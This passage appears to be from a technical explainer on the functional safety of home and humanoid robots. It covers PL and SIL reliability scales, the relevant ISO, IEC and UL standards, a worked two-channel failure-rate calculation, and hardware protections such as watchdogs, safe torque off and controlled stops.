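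IEC 61508, the cross-industry standard for electronic safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels (SIL) instead. According to the German electrical industry association ZVEI, the related machinery standard IEC 62061 adopts the basic features and terms of IEC 61508, so machine builders can work with either scale. The two scales correspond because both use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

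| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | Safety integrity level | Average time between failures at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | None | 1.1 to 11 years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 11 to 38 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 38 to 114 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | e (no higher level exists) | 4 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

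A failure counts as dangerous here if the speed limit stops working and the robot keeps running. It can hurt someone only if the learned controller also tries to go too fast. The times in the last column are averages over many robots and don't predict how long one robot will last. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the border between PL c and PL d, about 876 of 100,000 robots switched on all year would lose their speed limit.

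IEC 61508 has a second set of bands for protections that act less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. Those bands give the probability that the protection fails when needed. A household robot's bumper and speed limit will probably act far more often, so the hourly failure rates apply.

A low failure rate isn't enough for a grade. *When Two Isn't Better Than One*, an article by the chip maker Analog Devices, lists two further requirements of IEC 61508. The design must be free of systematic errors, and the hardware must meet minimums for fault tolerance and for the share of its failures that are safe or detected. These minimums keep designers from relying too much on an optimistic reliability figure. ISO 13849-1 has similar categories, which set rules for a circuit's structure. In Category 3, for example, a single fault must not disable the safety function.

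### The standards for home robots

ISO 13482 is the standard that best fits the example robot. The edition in force (ISO, 2014) covers personal care robots that stay on the ground and travel no faster than 20 km/h. It divides them into mobile servants, physical assistants that support a person's movement, and person carriers. The example robot is a mobile servant.

In June 2026 ISO still listed the second edition as a final draft in the approval phase, so a maker could not yet treat it as an adopted standard. National standards bodies voted in late 2024 on an earlier public draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024). That draft widens the scope to service robots in general, both personal and professional, and drops the clauses on person carriers, though its details may have changed since.

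For most hazards, the 2024 draft follows the Machinery Regulation's order for reducing risk and adds a step for verifying the result. It covers safety functions for stopping, speed, force, stability, obstacle sensing and limits on where the robot may operate. A binding annex sets the reliability these functions need, and a further annex shows how to derive a PL or SIL from the severity of harm, its probability and the chance of avoiding it. The draft also tells designers who use data from some older machinery standards to check whether the figures suit elderly people and children.

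The draft includes new rules on cybersecurity. Judging by its table of contents, cybersecurity and data privacy together take up little more than a page, while the annex on required reliability takes up about seventeen. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that the drafters were mostly thinking about faults.

IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) includes a wider criticism by Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea. He objects that the revision sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement for the complexities of people and robots working together. His point about tests is overstated if taken literally, because the 2024 draft gives example methods for evaluating braking distance and for robots that board lifts. Enforcement is also a job for authorities rather than for a voluntary standard. His point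 about limits is stronger. A required PL specifies how reliably a force limiter must work but not the force at which it should act, so two makers could both comply even if one chose 50 newtons and the other 150.

Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers mostly fall outside the draft because the IEC 60335 series for household appliances already covers them. Under the general part, IEC 60335-1, the maker checks safety-related software against a list of faults in the electronics, such as a memory bit stuck at one value or a clock running at the wrong speed, and shows that the software controls each of them. This differs from ISO 13849-1, which uses a calculated failure rate. The 2020 edition of IEC 60335-1 added rules on unauthorised access, transmission errors and software downloads for appliances that communicate over public networks. Checking against a fault list suits a simple appliance with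 one small processor. It would be a weak basis for a robot with an arm, whose hazards depend on the actions the software selects as well as on whether the processor works.

The new draft of ISO 13482 applies to a robot with several intended uses if any of them is within its scope, so it would cover a robot that both vacuums and fetches mugs.

In North America, the safety standard UL 3300 covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, including those for consumers. It applies to the whole product, so it addresses electric shock and fire as well as the hazards of movement. Since US law has no mandatory standard for home robots in general, a voluntary one like UL 3300 can matter a lot to retailers and insurers.

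Balancing robots have the least complete set of standards. BSI, the British standards body, says work on ISO 25785-1 began because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that must actively keep their balance, and the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, leaves out the risks of moving around. In June 2026 ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft, an earlier stage than the final draft of ISO 13482. Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea (2026) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028, which she considers fast.

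ISO 25785-1 will not apply to humanoids in homes because it covers only workplaces closed to the public. For household robots, it refers to other standards such as ISO 13482. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 includes clauses on stability, but they must cover every kind of service robot. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather (2025) argues that existing standards overlook dynamic stability and contact with untrained users. Both issues apply to home humanoids, but the most detailed work on balance is for factories, where employers can train the people around the robot.

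| Document | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Published |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots | Final draft in June 2026 |
| IEC 60335-1 and its parts for vacuum cleaners and mowers | Household appliances, including robotic ones | Published |
| UL 3300 | Consumer and commercial service robots | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industry | Committee draft in June 2026 |
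| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Working draft in April 2026 |

### A calculation with two channels

Suppose the example robot needs PL e for its speed limit. A single channel, meaning one chain of speed sensor, processor and switch, is unlikely to be reliable enough, so the maker installs two. Either channel can stop the robot on its own, an arrangement called one-out-of-two, or 1oo2.

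Let λ be the rate at which one channel fails dangerously without anyone noticing, here 10⁻⁶ per hour. Let T be the time between tests that would reveal such a failure, here 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A single cause, such as an overheated enclosure, can make both channels fail at once. Let β be the share of λ that comes from such common causes, here 2 percent.

The independent failures come first. Each channel suffers them at the rate (1 − β)λ, so the probability that one channel fails during a test interval is about (1 − β)λT. The probability that both do is the square of that. Dividing by T gives a rate per hour:

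(1 − β)²λ²T = 0.98² × (10⁻⁶)² × 1,000 ≈ 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Failures with a common cause disable both channels immediately, so their rate doesn't depend on the test interval:

βλ = 0.02 × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁸

The sum is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is within the band for PL e and SIL 3. Common-cause failures account for 95 percent of it. The second channel makes the speed limit about 48 times as reliable as a single channel would, rather than the roughly 1,000 times it would achieve without common causes. In the fleet of 100,000 robots, about 18 a year would lose their speed limit, compared with 876 if each had a single channel.

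Rausand and Lundteigen derive both terms in *Calculation of PFH*, their lecture slides for the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They assume that failure rates are constant, count only undetected dangerous failures, and allow at most one failure of the whole pair in each test interval. The formula above also assumes that the two channels are equally reliable and that the test finds every hidden failure. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) describes constant failure rates as a useful approximation during a component's useful life. A constant rate wouldn't describe a bumper switch that is wearing out.

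Changing T or β shows where the effort should go:

| Test interval | Common-cause share β | Independent failures per hour | Common-cause failures per hour | Total per hour | PL band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | e |
| 1,000 hours | 2% | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | e |
| 1,000 hours | 10% | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| 20 years | 2% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | d |

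With a test interval of 1,000 hours, testing twice as often would barely help because common-cause failures already dominate. Halving β would nearly halve the total. If nobody ever tests the channels, hidden failures accumulate. The independent and common-cause terms become equal at a test interval of about 20,800 hours, or 2.4 years, and over 20 years independent failures dominate. The approximation somewhat overstates them at that length, but the total still does not meet PL e. Households don't carry out safety tests, so the robot needs to test both channels itself, perhaps each time it docks to charge.

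The formula leaves out detected failures because it assumes that the machine goes to a safe state as soon as it detects one. If it doesn't, someone has to repair the fault before the protection is next needed. In an example from Rausand and Lundteigen, a function is needed about once a week and takes 24 hours to repair, so the chance that it is needed during the repair is roughly 14 percent. The example robot can stop and stay stopped, but a walking humanoid still has to keep its balance, so leaving detected failures out of its calculation makes it look more reliable than it is.

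The maker also has to add up the dangerous-failure rates of every part in the chain. If the two-channel part contributes 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour but a single power switch behind it contributes 10⁻⁶, the speed-limiting function as a whole falls to PL c.

### How β gets its value

The result depends mostly on β, which is usually set by convention rather than measured. ISO 13849-1 sets it at 2 percent if the design has enough precautions against common-cause failures. According to IFA, the standard lists eight kinds of precaution, each worth a number of points, and the design needs at least 65 out of 100.

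The precautions include separate wiring, overvoltage protection and resistance to electromagnetic interference. Diversity, or building the two channels differently, is worth 20 points, so a design can reach 80 points with two identical channels that run the same program. This is reasonable for heat and interference. But Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, analyse common-cause failures in terms of a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several parts to that cause. If the root cause is a programming mistake, the coupling factor is the shared program, and separate wiring does not prevent the failure.

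### Software errors and attacks

A speed limiter may count milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after 49.7 days. If the programmer forgot to allow for this, the limiter may stop working at that moment. Two channels that run the same program and were switched on together will then fail together, in every robot that has been running for 49.7 days. β is 100 percent for this mistake, but the calculated figure remains 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

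Nobody can predict when a particular solder joint will crack, but a large number of joints crack at a fairly steady average rate. Software doesn't wear out. A programming mistake is present from installation and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, so there is no constant failure rate λ to put in the formula. Analog Devices notes that engineers generally think the contribution of such systematic faults can't be quantified. A reader disagreed in part, replying that the common-cause factor β should cover some systematic errors because the checklist in IEC 61508 includes questions about design reviews. The checklist gives the maker some credit for careful work, but β doesn't measure how many mistakes the reviewers missed, and it doesn't change when a new release introduces another mistake.

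The standards deal with software by regulating how people write it. IFA says that the measures against systematic faults become stricter as the required PL rises. They include a written specification, reviews, tests and control over later changes. A software grade therefore reflects the care taken in development. There is good reason to think this care reduces errors, but nobody can convert it into a number of failures per hour with much confidence.

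Attacks fit the calculation even less well. The rate of successful attacks may be zero for years, and then somebody finds an attack that works on every robot of that model. Adding more identical channels wouldn't help, because an attack that works on one will probably work on the others.

### Security standards for machinery

IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, uses assumptions about the attacker instead of failure rates. Its security levels run from 1, for casual or accidental misuse, to 4, for a skilled attacker with extensive resources and strong motivation. The designer groups parts of the system with similar security needs into zones and controls the connections between zones. On the example robot, the safety controller could be one zone and the main computer another, with a narrow connection between them.

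A security level isn't a probability, so nobody can add it to a PFH. A speed limit could have a high PL and almost no security. The series was also developed for factories, where the plant's owner has staff who manage accounts and install patches. In a home, the maker has to do nearly all of that work.

IEC TS 63074 is a technical specification for identifying security weaknesses that could disable or degrade a machine's safety functions. It draws on IEC 62443 for ways to address those weaknesses. For the example robot, the designer would start with the speed limit, ask who or what could change the 0.5 in its settings, and protect each of those routes. This is more useful than a general security review, which might focus mostly on the camera images and leave the speed setting for later. Phoenix Contact, a maker of industrial electronics, notes that the revised ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 also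 address how cybersecurity affects functional safety.

EN 50742 is a planned European standard on protecting machinery against corruption, the subject of section 1.1.9 of the Machinery Regulation. It would give makers technical requirements, where the regulation requires only adequate protection. The European standards body CENELEC circulated a draft for comment in 2025. Even after adoption, the standard would give makers a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it.

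The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, a safety standard for factory robots, contains cybersecurity requirements (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). The equivalent clause for home robots was still in a final draft in mid-2026. In February 2026 the testing company SGS confirmed that a series of robot arms from the maker DOBOT met the ISO 10218 cybersecurity requirements. SGS says its assessment covered access control, protection of the configuration and secure software updates (SGS, 2026).

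### Learned systems in safety functions

The hardware running a neural network that detects people and stops the wheels can fail at random like any other hardware, but the network's most important errors come from what it learned. It may miss a child under a blanket even when every component works.

The older standards discourage this kind of design. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more open to the idea and sorts AI systems in two ways. Its usage levels describe how close the AI is to the safety function. They range from AI that makes decisions within the function to AI that is separated well enough to have no effect on it. Its technology classes describe how well engineers can justify the AI:

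- Class I: existing functional-safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and methods for achieving them.
- Class III: engineers have no satisfactory set of properties and methods.

The example robot's learned controller is outside the speed-limit function, but it can still affect safety indirectly. If it often commands excessive speeds, the robot depends on the limiter more often. If the maker added the person detector and relied on it to stop the wheels, the detector's network would be making decisions inside a safety function. That is the most demanding use, and a deep network would hardly qualify for Class I.

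TR 5469 is guidance and contains no requirements to certify against. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements as well as guidance and examples. ISO and IEC were still drafting it in 2025.

Testing could in principle show that a person detector is reliable enough, but it would take millions of hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for PL d, the maker needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. PL e needs about 30 million. A fleet of 1,000 test robots running day and night would take 125 days to reach 3 million hours, and the result would apply only to homes like those in the test.

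That evidence would also apply only to the version of the network the maker tested. If the maker replaces the network every month, those 1,000 robots collect about 720,000 hours on each version, less than a quarter of what PL d requires. The maker could argue that a small change preserves most of the earlier evidence, but would need a reason to believe that the new network doesn't fail where the old one worked.

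## Safety hardware that works independently of the main computer

A bumper switch is much easier to test than a neural network because it has only two states, open and closed, and engineers can try both. Simple hardware outside the main computer is therefore usually the easiest protection to trust. Feng and colleagues call the layer of sensors, motors and power supplies the last line of defence against physical harm.

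The table lists the example robot's protections in order from the motor outward. It also includes cliff sensors, which the example robot doesn't need because it runs on a single level floor, but which are necessary near stairs.

| Protection | Input | Action | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak motors and soft structure | None | Limits force and energy in every collision | Any bad command | A long squeeze within the motors' strength |
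| Current or torque limit in the drive | Measured motor current | Caps the torque | A command for too much force, a jammed joint | The momentum of a moving robot |
| Safe torque off | A signal from the safety controller or stop button | Stops the drive from producing torque | Any movement command, however wrong | Coasting, a falling load |
| Brakes | Loss of the brakes' own power | Hold a wheel or joint by friction | Rolling or sagging after a power cut | Worn linings, a trapped person |
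| Bumper | Pressure on a switch | Triggers safe torque off | An obstacle the cameras missed | Contact above or below the bumper |
| Cliff sensor | Infrared light reflected from the floor | Stops the wheels | A step missing from the robot's map | An edge on a side without a sensor |
| Stop button | A person's hand | Triggers safe torque off | Any danger that someone notices | Danger when nobody is near |
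| Watchdog timer | A regular signal from the main computer | Stops the robot if the signal is late | A crashed or frozen computer | A running computer that sends bad commands |
| Dual-channel safety controller | Two sets of sensors | Either channel triggers safe torque off | Excess speed, a failure in one channel | An error that both channels share |

### Limits at the motor

The benefit of weak motors and soft surfaces is hard to judge from a specification sheet. 1X lists a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250 for NEO. Car-safety engineers calculate this number from the acceleration of the head during a blow:

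HIC = maximum of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

Acceleration is in multiples of gravity (g) and time is in seconds. A steady 49 g for 15 milliseconds gives a HIC of about 250, whereas US car-crash rules allow 700 for an average-sized male dummy. 1X's figure is encouraging, but the company doesn't say which part of NEO hit the head, how fast it was moving or who ran the test. iFixit, a repair website, lists the same value among NEO's specifications, but that isn't a second measurement. HIC also doesn't measure the risk of injury to fingers, eyes or necks.

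Current limits restrict sustained force, because a motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current. Suppose each of the example robot's two wheel motors produces 0.05 newton-metres per ampere, the gears multiply that by 20, and the wheels have a radius of 0.1 metres. Each ampere in a motor then adds 10 newtons of push. A limit of 4 amperes per motor caps the robot's total push at 80 newtons, even if the learned controller commands full speed while someone's leg is stuck between the robot and a cupboard.

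The force a robot arm can apply also depends on where along the arm it touches a person. If the shoulder motor has enough torque to lift 2 kg at a reach of 0.6 metres (about 12 newton-metres), the arm can press with 20 newtons at the hand but with 118 newtons at a point 0.1 metres from the shoulder. Covering the joints keeps fingers away from the places where the force is greatest. 1X says NEO's covers make its surface entirely pinch-proof, another claim without a published test.

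A current limit can be set in the drive's software or built into the circuit, for example by using a power supply that cannot deliver more current. A software limit is easier to tune but also easier to change by mistake. Fauna Robotics describes Sprout's torque limits as software-level, like its 12-newton grip limit. Humanoid.guide's *Fauna Robotics Unveils Sprout 29 DOF Humanoid Developer Platform* notes that the company had not detailed the robot's safety certifications or force-limiting mechanisms. *Fauna Sprout* explains more of the design but gives no collision measurements or results from tests with deliberately introduced faults.

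### Safe torque off and brakes

The motors in most robots turn only while a drive switches current between their windings in the right order. The safe torque off function blocks the switching signals, so the motor produces no driving torque. Even a damaged drive can't keep the motor turning, although if two of the drive's power transistors fail as short circuits, the motor may jerk through part of a turn before it stops. For a motor with four pairs of magnetic poles, the jerk is at most 45 degrees, or about 4 millimetres of travel at the example robot's wheels.

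Kollmorgen's *STO (Safe Torque Off)*, a manual page for an industrial drive, gives the function a good reliability rating but tells machine builders to assess the rest of the safety chain themselves.

Removing torque doesn't slow a moving robot. Brakes can, and designers usually choose brakes that a spring closes and electricity holds open, so they engage when the power is cut. However, Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction*, part of an industrial arm's manual, says the arm's brakes are meant to hold a pose rather than slow the arm, and that frequent use of safe torque off can wear them out. Doosan recommends a controlled stop in most cases.

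Industrial standards distinguish three kinds of stop, which Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* summarises for another robot arm:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 slows the joints to a standstill and then removes power.
- Category 2 slows the joints to a standstill and keeps them powered while the safety system checks that they stay still.

A controlled stop works only if the drive still responds to commands. A cautious designer therefore gives the safety controller a timer that removes torque and applies the brakes after, say, half a second, whether or not the controlled stop has worked.

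Brakes can also trap people. If the arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, a brake that holds the arm in place keeps the hand pinned. The person could get free if the joints were backdrivable, meaning that they move easily when pushed, and 1X lists NEO's drives as 95 percent backdrivable. But such joints also give way under the arm's own weight. The designer has to decide for each joint whether trapping someone or letting the arm fall is the greater danger, or provide a release that works without power.

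### Bumpers, cliff sensors and the stop button

A bumper reacts only after contact, so it prevents a hard push only if the robot can stop within the distance the bumper compresses. Suppose the example robot's bumper compresses by 3 centimetres, the wheels start braking 0.1 seconds after contact, and the robot then slows at 2 m/s². At 0.2 metres per second, it travels 2 centimetres before braking and 1 centimetre while braking, which uses the full 3 centimetres. At its present limit of 0.5 metres per second, it needs about 11 centimetres to stop. The bumper would still shorten the push, but the person's leg would have to move or absorb the remaining 8 centimetres or so.

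Cliff sensors shine infrared light downwards and detect its reflection. Designers can make the robot stop when there is no reflection, so a failed light or a dirty lens stops the robot instead of letting it fall down the stairs. The drawback is that a black carpet may reflect too little light and cause a false alarm, which gives the owner a reason to want the sensors turned off.

A stop button is wired on the same principle. The robot can move only while current flows through the button's closed contacts, so either pressing the button or a broken wire stops it. The robot should then stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it. A stop command in a phone app is useful but doesn't replace the button, because the home network or the main computer may have failed.

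heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* says that humanoids have no shutdown devices comparable to the familiar emergency-stop button. That is now too sweeping, since Ding and colleagues connected an ordinary industrial button to a Unitree G1 humanoid by radio. What the robot should do when someone presses it is a harder question.

### Watchdogs and the stopping distance

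A watchdog is a timer that expires unless another part keeps resetting it. The example robot's main computer sends the safety controller a short message every 20 milliseconds. If no message arrives before the timer expires, the safety controller stops the robot. Without the watchdog, a drive could keep following the last speed command after the main computer froze.

Suppose the maker wants to raise the speed limit to 0.8 metres per second. The robot's stopping distance is the distance it travels before braking starts plus the distance it travels while braking:

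d = vt + v²/2a = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.8²/(2 × 2) = 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24 metres

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. The 30 kg robot starts with ½ × 30 × 0.8² = 9.6 joules of kinetic energy. The distance and the energy are both more than double their values at the current limit.

Half of the 0.1-second reaction time is the watchdog's timeout, and the other half is the time the electronics and brakes need to act. A slower watchdog lengthens only the first part of the movement, but it can make a collision much worse. The last column of the table assumes that a person's leg is 0.2 metres ahead when the main computer sends its last message.

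| Watchdog timeout | Total reaction time | Stopping distance | Energy left on reaching the leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.10 s | 0.24 m | 2.4 J |
| 0.10 s | 0.15 s | 0.28 m | 4.8 J |
| 0.20 s | 0.25 s | 0.36 m | 9.6 J |
| 0.50 s | 0.55 s | 0.60 m | 9.6 J |

With a timeout of 0.2 seconds or more, the robot reaches the leg before it has begun to brake. If the drives took torque commands instead of speed commands, a frozen command could also make the robot accelerate during the delay. Accelerating at 1 m/s² for 0.55 seconds would raise its energy to 27 joules unless the separate speed limit acted first.

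A very short timeout causes unnecessary stops whenever the main computer is briefly busy. If this annoys customers, the maker will be tempted to lengthen the timeout, but a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second travels another 8 centimetres before stopping for each tenth of a second added. Feng and colleagues propose the response time of hardware safety interlocks as one measure of how controllable a robot is, which would at least make the added delay visible.

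The calculation also depends on how hard the robot actually brakes. If it had no brakes and drag slowed it at 0.3 m/s², it would need 1.15 metres to stop. But a tall robot can tip forward if it brakes too hard. It starts to tip when its deceleration exceeds gb/h, where b is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of that centre. With b at 0.15 metres and h at 0.5 metres, the limit is 2.9 m/s². If the robot holds a heavy pot high in front, b might fall to 0.10 metres and h rise to 0.7 metres. The limit is then 1.4 m/s², and the 2 m/s² stop would tip the robot over. The maker would have to restrict where the arm can be while the robot drives, or lower the speed.

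### How two channels check each other

The watchdog doesn't detect a dangerous speed command if the main computer still sends its messages on time. The dual-channel safety controller covers this case by enforcing a speed limit. Each channel has its own processor, speed sensor and way to trigger safe torque off, and either can stop the robot alone.

The channels also exchange their readings. The difference between 0.42 and 0.44 metres per second is small enough to ignore. If one channel reads 0.30 and the other 0.45 for longer than a few hundredths of a second, something is broken, even though both readings are below the limit. The controller allows that short delay because two sensors or switches never respond at exactly the same moment. With only two channels, it can't determine which reading is correct, so it stops the robot. Stopping a wheeled robot does little more than interrupt its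 task.

Comparison finds only faults that change a reading, so it can't find faults in parts that haven't moved for months, such as a switch that would fail to open when needed. Self-tests look for these faults. When the example robot docks, each channel in turn withdraws its permission for torque and checks that the drive responds. The robot also presses its bumper against the dock to check that both channels register the contact. Many industrial safety controllers also test their outputs during operation by switching them off for less than a millisecond, which is too short for the motor to react.

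Ding and colleagues describe such checks in a Siemens emergency-stop example. The system compares the button's contacts with each other and monitors two contactors (electrically operated power switches) to confirm that they open. In the calculation, these checks count as finding at least 99 percent of dangerous failures.

A memory test can confirm that the speed limit hasn't changed by accident. The safety controller calculates a checksum, a number derived from the stored data, and compares it with the expected one. If a cosmic ray changed the limit from 0.5 to 1.5, the checksum would no longer match. The test would still pass if the maker's own update wrote 1.5 with a new matching checksum.

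Both channels can agree and be wrong if they share any of the following:

- **Power.** A surge can damage both processors at once, and a sagging supply can make both behave unpredictably. A separate voltage monitor should remove torque before the supply leaves the safe range. Texas Instruments' *Integrating Voltage Monitoring for Safe Power Implementation* (2024) treats this kind of supervision as part of a robot's functional-safety rating.
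- **Clocks.** The channels calculate speed by dividing distance by time. If they share a clock that runs 60 percent too fast, both read 0.5 metres per second when the robot is moving at 0.8. If the clock runs too slowly, the watchdog's timeout gets longer.
- **Sensors.** Two processors that read one sensor on a motor shaft will both miss a slipping wheel coupling. A second sensor on the wheel, or a motion sensor in the body, gives the controller something to compare.
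- **Software.** A shared program or a shared service route can disable both channels at once.

Makers of industrial arms publish much more about such protections than makers of home robots. Hyundai Robotics' *1.2.1 Safety functions* lists 19 items for a collaborative arm, including monitoring of joint torque, tool force, momentum and power. Doosan Robotics gives a failure rate for its safe torque off function. 1X's specifications for NEO name the main computer but no safety controller, brakes or watchdog, so a buyer can't tell whether it has them.

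### When removing power creates the danger

The springs in the example robot's arm balance the weight of the arm but not of what it carries. If the motors lose torque while the arm holds a 2 kg pot 0.8 metres above the floor, the pot can gain nearly 16 joules as it falls, which is more than the kinetic energy of the whole robot moving at 0.8 metres per second. The pot's contents may also be hot. Kollmorgen warns that a drive can't hold a vertical load during safe torque off, and that the load needs a mechanical block. A brake in the shoulder would hold the pot up but could trap someone.

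The gripper is even harder to make safe, because it should stay closed if it is holding a pot but should open if it is holding a finger, and a simple safety controller cannot distinguish the two. Limiting the grip to a few newtons and letting a spring maintain it is a reasonable compromise for light objects. That grip is probably too weak for a full pot, so the maker may have to rule out some tasks.

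Cutting power to a two-legged robot can make it fall, and Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. If a robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above its ankles, an uncorrected lean of 1 degree grows to about 14 degrees within a second. A crashed computer takes far longer than that to restart, so it can't recover the robot's balance in time.

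The dual-channel approach doesn't transfer easily to balancing robots, because stopping the motors whenever the two channels disagree would make the robot fall. The robot needs to keep operating after a fault. With three channels, it could follow the two that agree, but this doesn't help if a knee motor fails. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, observes that humanoids combine characteristics of nearly every existing category of mobile robot. Humanoids can use protections from industrial arms for their own arms but not for their balance systems.

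### A controlled stop on two legs

Ding and colleagues tested a Unitree G1 in a factory-style cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. An industrial safety controller outside the robot received signals from a stop button and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone entering. The controller sent the stop command by radio to a program on the robot's own computer, which passed a command to the balance software to halt and stand. That computer had no safety rating and also ran the balance software, so carrying out the stop still depended on the robot, even though the external safety equipment was independent of it.

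The light curtain took 11 milliseconds to respond, and the robot took another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst case of about 1.1 seconds for the whole chain, assuming the radio link's normal delay. With the 192 milliseconds that the link's watchdog allows, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds, which matches the slowest of their communication-loss trials. The wheeled example robot needs 0.5 seconds.

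Part of the delay in stopping is unavoidable. A robot with both feet down can slow quickly, but one in the middle of a step generally has to put the raised foot down first, because an abrupt halt can make it fall.

In those trials, they interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time. This is a useful demonstration but weak evidence of reliability. If the trials were independent, 12 successes would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with the robot falling in up to 22 percent of stops.

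The delay also affects how far away people need to be. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning light curtains, uses an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person covers about 2.1 metres in 1.3 seconds, more than the width of the test cell. Homes have no light curtains, and people routinely stand closer than 2.1 metres. A controlled stop can limit how long a home humanoid keeps moving, but people already within reach have to be protected by the robot's low mass, low force and soft surfaces.

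Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, asked when such a stop works. Their emergency stop runs a fixed program that brings the robot to a standing pose with its arms in a default position. They defined a state's stoppability as the probability that the program gets the robot into this pose in time without the robot falling, colliding or moving a joint past its limit. To estimate it, they recorded a G1 picking up, carrying and placing an object, then replayed moments from the recordings in simulation and triggered the stop at each one.

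In a parallel set of runs generated entirely in simulation, the stop failed at about 28 percent of evenly sampled moments. In the typical failure, the robot stayed upright with its legs still, but its upper body hit something while moving to the default pose, because the stopping program had no information about the surroundings. Freezing the arms might prevent some of these failures, but a frozen arm can unbalance the robot or keep someone trapped. An emergency stop that moves the arms needs its own risk assessment.

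Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to predict these failures so that the robot could stop while it was still safe to do so. On five new runs of the real robot, with outcomes still determined by simulation, the network correctly identified 94.1 percent of the unsafe moments and 70.0 percent of the safe ones. In a separate simulation test with higher floor friction, the share of unsafe moments it identified fell from 88.8 to 74.7 percent, which is a concern for homes with rugs.

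They also reached accuracy above 99 percent in simulation with a stricter setting, and argue that this satisfies the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2. The argument isn't convincing, because a 1 percent failure probability corresponds to SIL 2 only for protections that act less than once a year, and that probability has to include failures of the sensors and computers as well as wrong predictions. No certification body has confirmed the claim.

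Another proposal is to let the robot sink slowly instead of dropping. *HUMANOID ROBOTS EXPERT TALK*, an announcement from the motor-drive maker Synapticon, promotes "Safe Active Damping", which replaces a hard shutdown with controlled resistance. Resistance in the knees would slow a collapse straight down, but it would do less for a robot already toppling over the edge of its foot, since its knees hardly need to bend for it to fall. Synapticon's *White paper "Advanced Functional Safety for Humanoid Robots"* calls the company's wider safety system the first "certifiable" solution of its kind. That doesn't mean the system has been certified, and Synapticon offers no independent test results with the claim.

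### Standing, kneeling and mechanical support

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their standing stop to Category 1, but a stop that never removes power is closer to Category 2. It can become a Category 1 stop if the robot then kneels or sits and power is removed. This also shortens the time the robot has to balance. If the balance system failed once in 1,000 hours, the chance of a failure would be about 0.1 percent during an hour of standing, but about 1.4 in a million during the five seconds it might take to kneel.

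Sprout can kneel, crawl and sit. Its makers train separate controllers for the movements between these positions, and the robot can refuse or abort a movement that would lead to an unsafe posture. If we assume that its centre of mass would drop 0.45 metres in a fall from standing and 0.25 metres in a fall from kneeling, kneeling reduces the energy of the fall from 100 to 56 joules, which is still dangerous. Kneeling is a good second step after a halt, but it's a poor response to a failure of the main computer because it requires working motors and software.

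A chair can support a robot's weight after the power goes off. Fauna Robotics says Sprout can sit on one where developers would hang other humanoids from a gantry. A chair is far more practical in a kitchen than a gantry, but it helps only if the robot is already sitting on it, while a gantry protects against a fall at any moment.

A wide wheeled base supports a robot all the time. Sunday, the maker of a home robot called Memo, says that cutting Memo's power in any state won't make it fall over or suddenly drop its weight. If so, Memo can use safe torque off much as the example robot does. Sunday doesn't support the claim with independent tests, such as cutting the power while the robot is braking with its arms raised and loaded, and it was still planning its first home trials for late 2026.

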